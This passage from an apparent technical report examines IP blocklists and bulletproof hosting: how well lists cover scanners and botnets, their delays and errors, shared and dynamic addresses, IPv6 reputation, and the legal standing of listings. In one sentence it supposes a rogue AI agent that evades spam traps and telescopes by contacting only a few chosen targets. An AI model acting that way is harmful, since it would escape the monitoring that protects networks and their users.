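The minister was already preparing fines when he named the two companies, so publicity was not the only pressure. In February 2021 he called for an end to the industry's "non-committal stance" (Government of the Netherlands, *Obligation for ICT firms to remove child pornography from servers*, 2021). Lone and colleagues think the improvements were unlikely to have happened without the joint effort by government and industry, but nobody can separate the effect of naming the companies from that of the coming law.

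Other hosts soon took NForce's place. Amarutu Technology, which had hosted very little of this material before, became the largest source in 2022. Across the hosts tested, the share of material removed within 24 hours fell from 87% to 40%. Lone, Gañán and van Eeten (2023) do not know why, but they note in *CSAM Hosting Monitor* that many of the new hosts had less experience and had not been under government pressure. The total volume fell in 2022, though they could not tell whether the decline would last.

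### When a bad rank helps a host

Public rankings work best on large, respectable organisations whose customers would be alarmed to see them listed. They seem to have less effect on an ordinary host when the abuse comes from paying customers, unless a government is also threatening fines.

A bulletproof host may even benefit from a high rank among the worst networks, because its customers want a provider that ignores complaints, and an independent publisher's ranking is more convincing than the host's own advertisement. A ranking of hosts by how long they keep abusive servers online would be especially useful to those customers.

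There is little direct evidence that criminals use rankings this way. The closest is research cited by Piscitello, which found that users of Russian-language forums had endorsed two linked networks, Prospero and Proton66, as "100% bulletproof". Reputation clearly matters in this market, but these recommendations came from other users, not from a public ranking. Ecatel's legal threats are evidence against such use, since a host that valued its rank as advertising would not have tried to suppress it.

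Stone-Gross and colleagues thought that rogue hosts "fear public attention", because once exposed they often stopped their malicious activities or lost their connections. In 2008, a public outcry led the transit providers of two notorious American hosts, Atrivo and McColo, to disconnect them. Those providers had respectable customers of their own. A ranking of bulletproof hosts would therefore probably do more good if it also named the companies that carry their traffic.

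## What blocklists catch, miss and get wrong

Blocklists and rankings can only put pressure on a host over abuse that somebody has recorded. A host loses no mail, transit or reputation if its criminal customers never appear on a list. Mistaken listings also harm honest customers. Both errors are hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of abusive addresses to compare a blocklist with.

### Coverage, false positives, overlap and delay

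Suppose 1,000 addresses are sending spam, and a blocklist has 400 entries, of which 380 are among the 1,000. Researchers would describe it using four measures:

| Measure | Definition | In the example | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Share of abusive addresses that the list contains | 380 of 1,000, or 38% | Nobody knows all the abusive addresses |
| False positives | Share of entries that should not be on the list | 20 of 400, or 5% | It is hard to prove that an address is innocent |
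| Overlap | Share of entries that another list also has | 25%, if another list has 100 of the 400 | It doesn't show which list is right |
| Listing delay | Time from the start of abuse to the listing | Two days, if spam starts on Monday and the entry appears on Wednesday | Researchers rarely see the abuse begin |

Researchers usually estimate a blocklist's coverage using a kind of abuse they can observe themselves. They look for false positives by checking the list for addresses that plainly don't belong there, such as those of popular websites. This gives only a minimum count, since an address that looks harmless to one observer may have attacked somebody else. Whether an entry is a mistake also depends on what the list is for. Both malware and legitimate software use Google's public DNS server at 8.8.8.8, so listing it might help an investigator but would cause serious disruption if a firewall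 used the list to block traffic.

The overlap between blocklists is easy to count and can hint at their coverage. A list containing a random half of all scanners should also contain about half the entries on any other accurate list of scanners. An overlap of 1% therefore suggests that at least one list is missing many scanners, or that the lists' operators monitor different parts of the internet. Researchers often measure listing delay from an address's first appearance on any list, which leaves out the time before anyone had listed it.

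### Scanners

Port scanning is one of the easiest kinds of abuse to count because many scanners contact addresses indiscriminately, including unused ones. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 free and commercial feeds of IP addresses. They tested the nine that listed scanners against a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses that records incoming traffic. They counted a source as a scanner if it contacted 25 of these addresses on the same port within five minutes.

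The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanners in three months. The nine feeds together contained fewer than 2% of them, and only about 10% of those that had contacted more than 10,000 telescope addresses in a day. But 85% of the feeds' entries appeared in the telescope's data, so the feeds mostly listed real scanners. The 2% may understate the share of machines the feeds caught, because an infected device that gets a new address every day could count as 90 scanners in three months.

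Deri and Fusco (2023), in *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness*, found much higher coverage with a stricter definition. They monitored an Italian hosting provider and a northern European university with ntopng, a traffic analysis tool they had developed. A source counted as a scanner only if it contacted at least 128 of a network's unused addresses in a day, not counting web traffic. They compared these scanners with six free lists that a firewall can download as a file. Three of the lists caught almost none, in one case because it tracks only certain malware. The others did better:

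| List | Scanners caught at the provider | Scanners caught at the university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stratosphere | 50.5% | 14.6% |
| Emerging Threats | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| DShield | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| All three together | 50.9% | 14.7% |

A source that reaches 128 unused addresses in one modest network is probably scanning much of the internet, which may explain why these figures are so much higher than 2%. The best list still did more than three times better at the provider than at the university, so an administrator can't assume a published figure will hold for their own network. Adding the other lists barely helped.

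Deri and Fusco also found that the best list contained, on average, 34% of serious attackers of all kinds at the provider. They took a sample of 500 attackers that the file-based lists had missed and checked them against cloud services, which collect reports from many sources and answer queries about one address at a time. The services already listed more than 60% of them, but a firewall cannot easily use this information because the free plans allowed between 50 queries a week and 1,000 a day.

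Publishers of file-based lists may also leave out addresses out of caution. AbuseIPDB, one of the cloud services, listed 98% of a sample of 500 scanners from the provider's network but assigned full confidence to only 25%. A firewall that blocked every address in AbuseIPDB would have stopped nearly all these scanners, but it would also have blocked any address that users had reported by mistake.

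This caution seemed to work, because none of the visitors that ntopng rated as harmless or nearly so were on any of the six lists. Li and colleagues, however, found addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, in 21 of their 47 feeds. Twelve feeds contained reserved addresses that should never appear on the public internet, which suggests that nobody was doing basic checks. The two results are compatible because Deri and Fusco checked machines that connected to their networks. Large websites mostly receive connections rather than start them, so the test would have missed websites that were wrongly listed.

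### What the MaxiDed records showed

When Dutch and Thai police shut down the bulletproof host MaxiDed in May 2018, they seized more than seven years of its records. The records listed its servers, so Noroozian and colleagues could check how many of them outsiders had noticed.

In 2017 MaxiDed's customers used 906 IP addresses and 3,573 domains. Spamhaus's domain blocklist, the DBL, flagged 696 of the domains (19%) and 40 of the addresses (4%). The other feeds with data for that year each flagged between 18 and 71 domains. Noroozian and colleagues called the results "quite disappointing" and took them to confirm that blocklisting generally does little to disrupt abuse.

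The figures only roughly measure how much abuse the lists caught, though. About a third of MaxiDed's customers never bought a server on which it allowed abuse, so some of the domains were probably harmless. Many others used their servers for file sharing, streaming or VPNs, while the feeds tracked spam, phishing, malware and botnets. The DBL is mainly a list of domains, so its 4% is a poor guide to how many of the addresses were on the SBL.

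MaxiDed was hard to see from outside because it had no autonomous system or address blocks of its own. Merchants on its platform resold servers they had rented from 394 ordinary hosting companies, and in most cases the registration records did not show that the addresses had been passed on. An investigator would have seen a few bad servers at each company. A blocklist publisher therefore had no MaxiDed network to put on DROP, and widening a listing would have hurt an ordinary host's customers.

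MaxiDed's customers also kept servers only briefly. They paid in advance, and the median lease was 31 days for the riskiest servers, which let them forge the sender addresses on their traffic. Complaints led the real hosts to shut down between 15% and 23% of servers early, depending on the type of abuse allowed. The rate was 16% even for servers on which MaxiDed did not permit abuse. When a host shut down one of the riskiest servers early, the customer lost a median of six paid days.

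Since customers bore these losses, a listing cost MaxiDed little directly. But its margins were thin. It charged only about 40% to 54% more for servers that allowed abuse than for similar ones that didn't, and over seven years it made about $280,000 in profit, before paying its staff, on revenue of $3.4 million. Noroozian and colleagues think even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. If they are right, blocklists could hurt a host like this even if they missed most of its servers, as long as they caused the merchants and their suppliers enough trouble that they raised their prices.

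### Botnet controllers

Botnet controllers are harder to hide than most servers, because infected machines need to find them. Alam, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *BotScan*, turned malware analysis into a way of searching for controllers that may not be on any list:

1. They ran 1,842 samples of malware for internet-connected devices, such as cameras and routers, and recorded the messages each sample sent to its controller.
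2. They chose 267 /24 blocks in which others had previously reported 288 controllers.
3. They sent the recorded messages to the addresses in those blocks, trying up to 20 open ports on each.
4. They counted an address as a live controller if it answered as a controller would. In a test on known servers, 98.8% of the addresses identified in this way really were controllers, but the method missed about a quarter of the controllers.

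The search found 382 live controllers. Three widely used threat feeds together listed all but 64 of them, or about 83%. In a second study, Alam and colleagues probed 38 of the blocks every two days for 20 days and found another 514 controllers, 48 of which were in none of the feeds.

This is far better coverage than for scanners, but the search covered only places where people had already found controllers, so coverage elsewhere is probably lower. More than half of the 382 belonged to Mozi and Hajime, botnets in which infected devices pass instructions to one another, so many of these "controllers" may be hijacked routers rather than servers rented from a tolerant host.

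The typical controller answered only about one probe in ten, so a researcher who checks an address once may well conclude that it is harmless. A publisher deciding whether to remove an entry may make the same mistake.

The study also provides evidence on whether neighbours of an abusive address are likely to be abusive too. In historical data on Mirai, a large family of device malware, reported controllers made up 0.75% of the addresses in a /24, or about two of the 256. In a /20, the share was less than a tenth of that. Looking near a known controller is a good way to find another, but blocking its whole /24 would mostly affect other machines.

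Coverage of malware domains was much lower in *Paint It Black* (2014), in which Kührer, Rossow and Holz tested 15 public malware blocklists. For most of the common malware families, all 15 together contained less than 20% of the malicious domains. Many entries were for parked domains, which no longer hosted anything of interest. Better feeds may explain the higher coverage in the BotScan result, but it is also much cheaper for malware to switch domains than for its operator to move a server.

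### Small overlaps and late entries

Blocklists overlap too little for most of them to be nearly complete. In Li and colleagues' data, 73% of scanner addresses appeared in only one feed, as did 88% of addresses used in password-guessing attempts. The figure was over 97% for botnets, malware, spam and attacks on software flaws. The pattern was much the same in 2016.

Expensive feeds are not obviously better. *A different cup of TI* compared feeds from two paid vendors and found few entries in common. Entries that appeared in both reached the slower one a month later on average. The study included interviews with 14 security professionals who used paid feeds, and most did not seem to mind poor coverage. They cared more about saving their analysts' time, which a long list full of doubtful entries would waste. Publishers therefore have some commercial reason to keep their lists short.

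Companies also keep much of what they learn to themselves. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared their findings. The paper's own survey of 18 practitioners suggests two reasons. Turning evidence of an attack into something shareable is mostly manual work, and 17 of the 18 worried about exposing sensitive information.

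A listing may also come too late. In most of the scanner feeds, the median entry appeared one to three days after the telescope first recorded the address, and in one feed it took almost nine days. Deri and Fusco found that within a day, 67% of the scanners that visited the university had also visited the Italian provider. A list two days behind would have missed most of those visits.

Delays can be longer for new attacks. Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tracked six serious software flaws from 2023 across 16 providers of threat data. The first addresses or domains linked to each flaw appeared 2 to 30 days after its disclosure, and the rest followed over several weeks. The slowest case was a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending files. The providers linked no addresses to it for 30 days, then published 44%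 of the eventual 149 at once and had nearly all of them five days later. Some of these addresses may already have been on lists for other reasons, in which case firewalls using those lists could have blocked them sooner.

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured how long other blocklists took to add phishing domains that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, had already listed. The median delay was 2.3 to 4.4 days for four lists, but 930.8 days for another. Even the faster lists had mean delays of more than 140 days, so they must have added some domains extremely late.

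The effect of a delay in listing an address depends on how long the abuser stays. If the delay were a month, the lease of one of MaxiDed's riskiest customers would be over by the time the listing appeared, and the listing would affect whoever rented the address next.

### Many people behind one address

A blocklist entry can be correct about the abuse and still block people who had no part in it, because many devices can share one public address. IPv4 addresses are scarce, so networks share them through network address translation (NAT). A home router does this for a family, and a mobile carrier or internet provider can do it for large numbers of unrelated customers, which is called carrier-grade NAT.

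The more people share an address, the more likely it is to be listed. If each person has a 1% chance of owning an infected device, an address with one user has a 1% chance of showing abuse. With 78 users, the chance is 1 − 0.99^78, or about 54%. Blocklists will therefore tend to list the addresses where a listing affects the most innocent people.

Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues looked for shared addresses on 151 public blocklists, including Spamhaus's, in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020). They used BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose users can look each other up. If two users with different identifiers answered at the same time from one address but on different ports, the address was shared. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and the lists had 45,100 such listings in total. Up to 78 BitTorrent users shared a single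 listed address.

The same researchers looked for dynamic addresses, which a provider reassigns from one customer to another. They used logs from RIPE Atlas, a project in which volunteers keep small measuring devices on their home networks. If a device got a new address about once a day, they treated the surrounding /24 as dynamic. They found 30,600 listings of dynamic addresses, on 53% of the blocklists.

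The true numbers are probably much higher, because the first method finds only addresses with several BitTorrent users and the second finds only ranges with a suitable device, mostly in Europe and North America. The longest listing of a reused address lasted 44 days, the full length of the second data collection period, so it may have continued afterwards. However, some ranges that the researchers treated as dynamic may have been only partly dynamic.

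RIPE Labs' *Reasons Dynamic Addresses Change* reports that some providers renumber their customers on a schedule, most often every 24 hours. An infected laptop on such a network can have a new, unlisted address the next morning, while its old address stays on the CSS blocklist for three days and is assigned to two or three other households in turn.

This usually does little harm to email, since the PBL already covers many home address ranges. It does more harm when a website or firewall uses the same data. Ramanathan and colleagues describe a person who had to solve puzzles to reach any site protected by Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the web, because someone else behind the same address was sending spam.

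In a survey of 65 network operators, 76% blamed dynamic addresses for errors in blocklists and 56% blamed NAT, according to APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020). Even so, 59% used lists to block traffic outright, while 35% used them to send traffic to a more sophisticated system for further inspection.

### Many websites behind one address

Websites share addresses even more than people do. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that only 0.2% of .com, .net and .org domains had an address to themselves in February 2025. One address at the website builder Squarespace served nearly 10 million domains. In 2022, Austrian internet providers followed court orders and blocked a few Cloudflare addresses to stop access to certain websites, which also made thousands of unrelated sites unreachable. One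 of the study's authors works for Cloudflare, which has an interest in discouraging this kind of blocking, but the figures on domains come from DNS records that others can check.

Hoang, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2020) concluded in *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* that blocklists cause very little collateral damage. They counted the domains hosted on each address in a collection of blocklists from July 2019, some of which included Spamhaus data. Almost 50% of the addresses hosted only one domain, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100.

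Both results can be true, because a few addresses host most of the web's domains while many others host one each. But a typical address is a poor guide to the total harm. If nine listed addresses host one site each and the tenth hosts 10,000, then 90% of the listings affect a single site, yet nearly all the affected sites are on the tenth address. Care by blocklist publishers doesn't fully explain the result. In Hoang and colleagues' main dataset, 70.5% of all IPv4 addresses hosted only one domain, so listed addresses were, if anything, more likely than others to be shared.

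### Residential proxies

Some abusers share addresses with innocent people on purpose. A residential proxy service sends its customers' traffic through home internet connections, so it appears to come from ordinary households. The householder may have agreed to this for money, or may have installed an app without realising what it did. If a blocklist publisher lists the address, the household's own traffic may be blocked, while the service gives its customer another address.

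The closest measurement of how quickly such a list goes out of date comes from Snowflake, a system that helps people avoid censorship by relaying their traffic through proxies run by volunteers. For *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026), researchers acted as a censor and collected as many proxy addresses as they could. When they stopped updating the list, it covered about 80% of the proxies they saw the next day and about 65% after a week. Commercial services may change addresses faster or slower than volunteers do.

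Scanners changed addresses much less often in Deri and Fusco's test at the Italian provider. The share of scanners caught by a four-day-old copy of the best list was only 1.4 percentage points lower than the share caught by a fresh copy. Many of those scanners were probably rented servers with fixed addresses.

A blocklist publisher that tracked a proxy service continuously could list most of its addresses at any given moment. But it would have to decide whether stopping the service's customers was worth also blocking the households that share those addresses. That decision is usually easy for email, but much harder for a shop or bank that wants those households as customers.

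### Which sources of abuse lists catch

Blocklists work best against abuse that is noisy, repeated and tied to a fixed address. Spam traps and telescopes record almost nothing from an intruder who contacts only a few chosen machines, and the same would be true of a rogue AI agent that behaved this way. None of the coverage studies above measured spam arriving at mail servers, so the table's first row is based on how spam traps work.

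| Source of abuse | How well lists catch it | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server that sends bulk spam for weeks | Well | It keeps hitting traps and many mail servers |
| Scanner that contacts much of the internet | Fairly well, on some networks | It reaches many unused addresses |
| Controller of a common botnet | Well near known controllers, uncertain elsewhere | Captured malware reveals its address |
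| Address block that a bulletproof host controls | Well, once investigators identify the host | The block stays in use, as most such prefixes on DROP did in Oliver and colleagues' study |
| Server rented for a month through a reseller | Badly | The tenant may leave before the listing appears |
| Attacker using a newly disclosed flaw | Badly at first | Feeds can take days or weeks to link addresses to it |
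| Intruder with a few chosen targets | Badly | Few sensors see the traffic |
| Infected device on a dynamic address | Briefly | The next customer inherits the listing |
| Customer of a residential proxy service | Badly | The customer changes address and the household stays listed |
| One abuser behind carrier-grade NAT or a large web platform | Often seen, but hard to block | A listing also hits everyone else on the address |

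## Why address-by-address reputation fails in IPv6

Blocklists struggle with IPv4 because many people can share one address, and with IPv6 because one person can have more addresses than any blocklist could hold. A publisher can list whole blocks of IPv6 addresses instead, but then has to guess how large a block the abuser controls.

### How many addresses one customer has

The first 64 bits of an IPv6 address normally identify a network, and the last 64 identify a device on it. The smallest ordinary network is therefore a /64, and many customers get more than one.

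| Prefix | /64 blocks inside it | Addresses | Who might hold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| /64 | 1 | 1.8 × 10^19 | A home, a server or a whole data centre |
| /56 | 256 | 4.7 × 10^21 | A home or small business |
| /48 | 65,536 | 1.2 × 10^24 | A home or a larger organisation |
| /32 | 4.3 billion | 7.9 × 10^28 | An internet provider or hosting company |

A single /64 has 4.3 billion times as many addresses as the whole of IPv4. A device can usually switch between them on its own, because the router supplies only the first half of the address and the device generates the rest. A change of address is not a sign of abuse, because Windows and macOS change addresses for privacy. They make outgoing connections from temporary addresses that change periodically, according to the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which develops DNS software.

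### A sender who uses each address once

A spammer who rents a server with the block 2001:db8:0:1::/64 can send a million messages a day, each from a new address, without running out. John Levine calculated in the 2010 CircleID article *Why DNS Blacklists Don’t Work for IPv6 Networks* that even a billion messages a second would take roughly a thousand years to use up a /64. The correct figure is about 585 years.

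If 1% of the messages reach spam traps, a publisher that lists single addresses adds 10,000 entries a day. The spammer never reuses an address, so these entries stop no spam, and listing addresses faster would not help. In IPv4, the same server would have one address, or at most a few hundred, and a listing would block its next message.

The useless entries also take up space. If they expired after three days, as they do on Spamhaus's CSS list, this one server would account for 30,000 entries at any time. A thousand such servers would account for 30 million, around ten times the current size of the CSS. Expiry keeps the list from growing forever, but its size now depends on the amount of spam sent rather than the number of machines sending it. Microsoft's *A Plan for Email over IPv6, part 2*, an old post from its mail-filtering team, put the world's spam at 250 billion messages a day. If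 each message came from its own address, one day's addresses would fill 4 terabytes at the minimum of 16 bytes each.

A firewall has limited room for blocklist entries. Gont and Gont (2023) warn in *Implications of IPv6 Addressing on Security Operations* that a device with a full blocklist may have to discard entries. An attacker who changes address often enough could therefore push other attackers off the list.

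### The argument over DNS caches

Levine was more worried about the DNS. A small mail server usually sends its blocklist lookups through a cache, which stores recent answers for reuse. If every message comes from a new address, every lookup goes to the publisher's servers and leaves an answer in the cache that nobody will need again. To make room, the cache discards older answers, including those for ordinary websites, and has to fetch them again later. Answers that an address is not listed take up space too. The publisher could cover a whole /64 with a wildcard, a single DNS record that answers for many names, but the cache would still store a separate answer for each address.

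In its IPv6 strategy, Spamhaus (2011) warned that "spread spectrum" spamming, which uses a different address for every message, could quickly overflow DNS infrastructure worldwide. It planned to publish its IPv6 lists as a B-tree, an index that groups sorted entries into blocks. A mail server could look up an address by fetching a few blocks, then reuse them for nearby addresses. Levine (2011) drafted a way to publish address ranges efficiently in the DNS, but the draft expired that September.

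By April 2012 Levine doubted that IPv6 would make blocklist lookups much harder on DNS caches. In CircleID's *IPv6 DNS Blacklists Reconsidered*, he pointed out that large mail systems download the lists and query their own copies, so they don't need a cache. Small systems do use one, but they seemed to get too few repeat connections from the same address to benefit from it. If so, caches were already full of blocklist answers that nobody reused. Levine's evidence was thin, since it came from one server with 100,000 connections a day and the answers of a few other operators. But the problem also had an easy fix, which was to tell caches not to store blocklist answers.

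A reader suggested looking up only the first 64 bits of each address. Levine replied that this would not shrink the problem enough, since there are still 2^64 possible /64s. It would stop the spammer in the example, who has only one /64, but a spammer with a /32 has as many /64s as IPv4 has addresses.

The cache problem seems to have been the least serious of the three. A large mail provider with its own copy of the list avoids it, but still gains nothing when the list includes an address the spammer has abandoned. The B-tree had not replaced ordinary lookups by 2023, when Spamhaus's documentation still showed a separate DNS name for each IPv6 address.

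Those long names caused another problem, even without a spammer. Many DNS servers now use QNAME minimisation, a privacy measure that reveals a name piece by piece, so that each server along the way learns only what it needs. An IPv4 lookup reveals four numbers, but an IPv6 lookup reveals 32 hexadecimal digits, each a separate piece. Popovich (2023) calculated in *QNAME Minimization and Spamhaus DNSBLs* that one lookup could turn into five queries for IPv4 and up to 33 for IPv6.

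The queries must run one after another. At 50 milliseconds each, 33 queries take 1.65 seconds, and checking one email can involve dozens of lookups. The relevant standard recommends stopping at ten queries, which still takes half a second. Popovich advised Spamhaus's users to turn the feature off for blocklist lookups. They lose no privacy, because the same Spamhaus server receives all the pieces anyway.

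### Listing a block instead

The obvious remedy is to list the spammer's whole block, here 2001:db8:0:1::/64, so that one entry covers every address the server can use. Publishers already do this in IPv4. In Microsoft's example, Spamhaus's PBL covered 650 million addresses in 200,000 lines, or 6 megabytes, compared with the 9.4 gigabytes needed to list them one by one.

Listing a whole prefix works only if the blocklist publisher knows where the spammer's block ends. If the host gives each customer a /48, a spammer whose /64 is listed has 65,535 others to move to. But if the host puts a whole data centre in one /64, the same entry blocks every customer there. Some cloud providers give each customer much less than a /64. Levine noted in *Running DNSBLs in an IPv6 World* (CircleID, 2012) that a hosting company might assign a /64 to a data centre, a rack, a server or part of a server, and that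 outsiders had no reliable way to tell which.

This is less of a problem for the SBL and DROPv6, where investigators can judge each range separately, but automatic lists need a general rule. A /64 is the natural minimum, and Spamhaus quotes official guidance that a site should get "at least one /64, and in most cases significantly more". Yet Gont and Gont found that in 2023 reputation lists and common tools against password guessing still generally blocked single IPv6 addresses. Some website operators treat each /64 as one user and make exceptions for hosts they know divide their addresses differently. No large mail provider appears to publish the block size it uses.

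Gont and Gont proposed starting small and widening the block as evidence accumulates:

| Block | When to add it | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| /128 (one address) | After abuse from the address | 1 hour |
| /64 | After 10 listed addresses inside it | 45 minutes |
| /56 | After 10 listed /64s inside it | 30 minutes |
| /48 | After 10 listed /56s inside it | 15 minutes |

Wider blocks expire sooner because they are more likely to affect innocent people. Widening a block resembles an escalation listing, but its purpose is to find out how much space the attacker controls, not to pressure the host. Ten hacked servers with ten different owners would still get a shared /64 blocked, just as one spammer with ten addresses would. An attacker with a /32 could also spread out across it. A defender would have to catch 1,000 addresses in the right places to block one /48, and a /32 contains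 65,536 /48s.

### How abusers use their addresses

All this assumes that abusers use many of the addresses available to them. But *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior* (Li and Freeman, 2020) found that most abusive accounts on Facebook used only one IPv6 address in a day, and that on average they used fewer IPv6 addresses than IPv4 ones. The study used samples of the site's traffic from early 2020 and millions of accounts that Facebook had identified as abusive.

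Li and Freeman then simulated a simple blocklist. They selected addresses or address blocks by the share of accounts using them that were abusive on one day, then checked which users the blocklist would have affected the next day.

| What the blocklist contains | Threshold for listing | Abusive accounts caught | Honest accounts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single IPv6 addresses | Any abusive account | 14.3% | 0.9% |
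| IPv6 /64s | Any abusive account | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Single IPv4 addresses | Any abusive account | 65.8% | 27.1% |
| Single IPv6 addresses | More than 10% abusive | 13.0% | 0.01% |
| IPv6 /64s | More than 10% abusive | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| Single IPv4 addresses | More than 10% abusive | 9.7% | 0.16% |

No website could accept blocking 27% of its honest users. At error rates a website might tolerate, blocking worked better on IPv6 than on IPv4. At the 10% threshold, listing /64s caught about twice as many abusive accounts as listing IPv4 addresses, with a similar error rate. IPv6 blocking did better because strangers rarely share an IPv6 address. Of the IPv6 addresses with an abusive account, 63% had no honest users that day, compared with 3.4% of the IPv4 addresses.

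However, even the best IPv6 rule missed almost four in five abusive accounts a day later, so a list of this kind goes out of date quickly. The results may also overstate how well IPv6 blocking works, especially against spammers with rented servers. Facebook caught most abusive accounts within a day, which gave them little time to change addresses, and attackers in 2020 may have had little reason to evade IPv6 blocks.

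Although most IPv6 addresses had few users, some had many. One /112, a block of only 65,536 addresses in AT&T's mobile network, had an estimated 2.3 million users in a week. A blocklist publisher that listed the block on the assumption that small blocks are safe to list would have cut off all of them. Li and Freeman thought such blocks were few and regular enough for defenders to recognise in advance.

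Scanners use more of the address space. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (Tanveer, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports 654 million unsolicited packets recorded at a South Asian internet provider between July 2023 and April 2024. Some scanners stayed within a /112, while others spread their traffic over a block as large as a /29, which contains 34 billion /64s. One of Amazon's networks and the Chinese academic network CERNET sent similar amounts of traffic, but Amazon's came from about 44,000 addresses in 336 /64s and CERNET's from 46 addresses in four. A list of single addresses would have needed almost a thousand times as many entries for Amazon's traffic as for CERNET's, while a list of /64s would have needed only 84 times as many.

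Not all of these scanners were malicious. Some belonged to research groups and security companies, and the companies that specialise in scanning accounted for 90% of the source addresses. But scanning is growing. Weekly scanning traffic at the servers of a large content delivery network, which stores copies of websites close to their users, rose from 10 to 60 million packets in early 2022 to about a billion two years later.

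IPv6 also makes scanners harder to detect. Network telescopes rely on scanners trying every address, which is impossible in IPv6. Tanveer and colleagues therefore had to attract scanners by announcing 27 small prefixes over BGP and, in some of them, registering domain names, running decoy services and obtaining security certificates. One scanner arrived seven seconds after a certificate appeared. The 27 prefixes received 98.4% of the traffic, although they were a tiny part of the provider's /32. A blocklist publisher that only waited for scanners on unused IPv6 addresses would miss most of them.

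### A standard for publishing block sizes

*Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths* (Gasser, Bush and colleagues, 2026) gives networks a way to state how much address space each customer gets. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, made it a Proposed Standard in May 2026. Gont and Gont's draft expired in December 2023.

Under the new standard, a network publishes a file with three values on each line. The entry "2001:db8::/32,56,1" means that each customer in that /32 has a /56 and does not share it with others. A blocklist publisher that catches a spammer there can list the surrounding /56 without listing other customers. The last value can show that, for example, 4,000 customers share a block through carrier-grade NAT, so website operators know not to treat them as one person.

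The network's entry in a regional registry's database links to the file. RIPE NCC's database had a dedicated field for this by November 2025, and networks elsewhere can put the link in a comment. A network can also sign the file through RPKI to prove that it holds the addresses.

A signature does not prove that the stated sizes are true. Gasser and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could invent small customers, then respond to a complaint by claiming to have disconnected one and moving the same activity to another block. It could also falsely report that many people share an address, so that websites hesitate to block it. The standard is most useful to honest hosts for protecting their customers from overly broad listings. For a bulletproof host, a publisher should ignore the file and look at the provider's whole allocation.

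### Pressure on hosts when addresses are plentiful

In March 2026, the share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 passed 50% for the first time (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). By country, the share ranged from 73% in France to 4% in Egypt. IPv6's share of traffic is much lower at the exchanges where networks connect to one another. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) reports about 8% for the Amsterdam exchange, and *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026) reports about 10% for Seattle.

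A public website can hardly refuse half its visitors, so it needs a way to judge IPv6 addresses. A mail server has more choice. Spamhaus predicted in 2011 that email would be among the last services to move to IPv6, because a few IPv4 addresses can handle a large organisation's mail. As long as honest senders can still deliver over IPv4, a mail server can turn away doubtful IPv6 connections and lose little. A host whose IPv4 ranges are on the SBL therefore can't escape the pressure just by moving its customers' mail to IPv6.

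Where abuse moves to IPv6, the early steps of an escalation become much less effective. Listing one address does not stop a customer who changes addresses, and listing the customer's block requires knowing its size, which usually only the host knows. The host's whole allocation is easier to identify because it appears in the registry's records, so the blocklist publisher has a reason to list the whole network sooner, which affects more bystander customers. Honest hosts therefore have a reason to publish accurate block sizes.

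Listing a bulletproof host's whole allocation may also hurt it less than in IPv4. IPv6 blocks are plentiful, and a host that can get another one cheaply has little reason to clean up the first. Blocklist publishers would then have to identify the host by things that are harder to replace, such as its transit providers, its owners and the domains its customers use. In 2011, Spamhaus was already planning to combine address lists with domain lists and with DKIM, a signature that shows which domain takes responsibility for a message.

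Judging larger blocks of addresses also makes removal harder. Blocklist publishers offer ways to remove single addresses, but ISC notes that "if we block by prefix, we will need to rehabilitate by prefix". It suggests that a data centre move its well-behaved services to a clean prefix, shut down the others, and reuse the old prefix once it is off the list. A host with spare addresses and competent staff can do this, but its customers can't do it themselves.

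## The legal standing and accountability of private blocklists

When a publisher lists a wide range of addresses, people who have done nothing wrong can lose mail or customers without a hearing. The law mostly allows this, though courts have rarely examined whether a particular listing was justified.

### Why a listing needs no court order

The university in the earlier example has no duty to deliver mail from the spammer at 192.0.2.99, so it can refuse the message without a court order. The blocklist's publisher doesn't need one either, because it only gives advice. In *e360 Insight, Inc. v. The Spamhaus Project* (2011), the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, noted that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email".

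The court made this remark while discussing what Spamhaus's staff were likely to know, so it did not settle whether a publisher can be liable. Even if a blocklist is only advice, a publisher that falsely calls a company a spammer may have defamed it, and one that wrongly drives away its customers may have to compensate it. In its terms for DROP, Spamhaus calls the lists "advisory" and excludes liability for losses, but those terms bind only the people who use the lists, and a listed host has not agreed to them.

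Companies that sell internet access have less freedom to refuse traffic than a university does. A 2015 EU regulation requires them to treat all traffic equally, with an exception for protecting the security of networks and users' devices. European regulators' guidelines list blocking known attack sources as an example. An access provider could probably justify using DROP under this exception, but would find it harder to justify blocking a host's harmless customers to pressure the host. The US adopted similar rules in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

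### When most large networks follow one list

The argument from free choice is strongest when networks make different choices. Suppose a company's customers are spread evenly over ten mail systems, and each system has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing the company's mail. If the systems decide independently, the chance that eight or more refuse it is about one in 600 million. If eight of them follow the same blocklist, and that list has a 5% chance of wrongly including the company, the company has at least a 5% chance of being unable to reach 80% or more of its customers by mail. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a shared list concentrates it on fewer companies.

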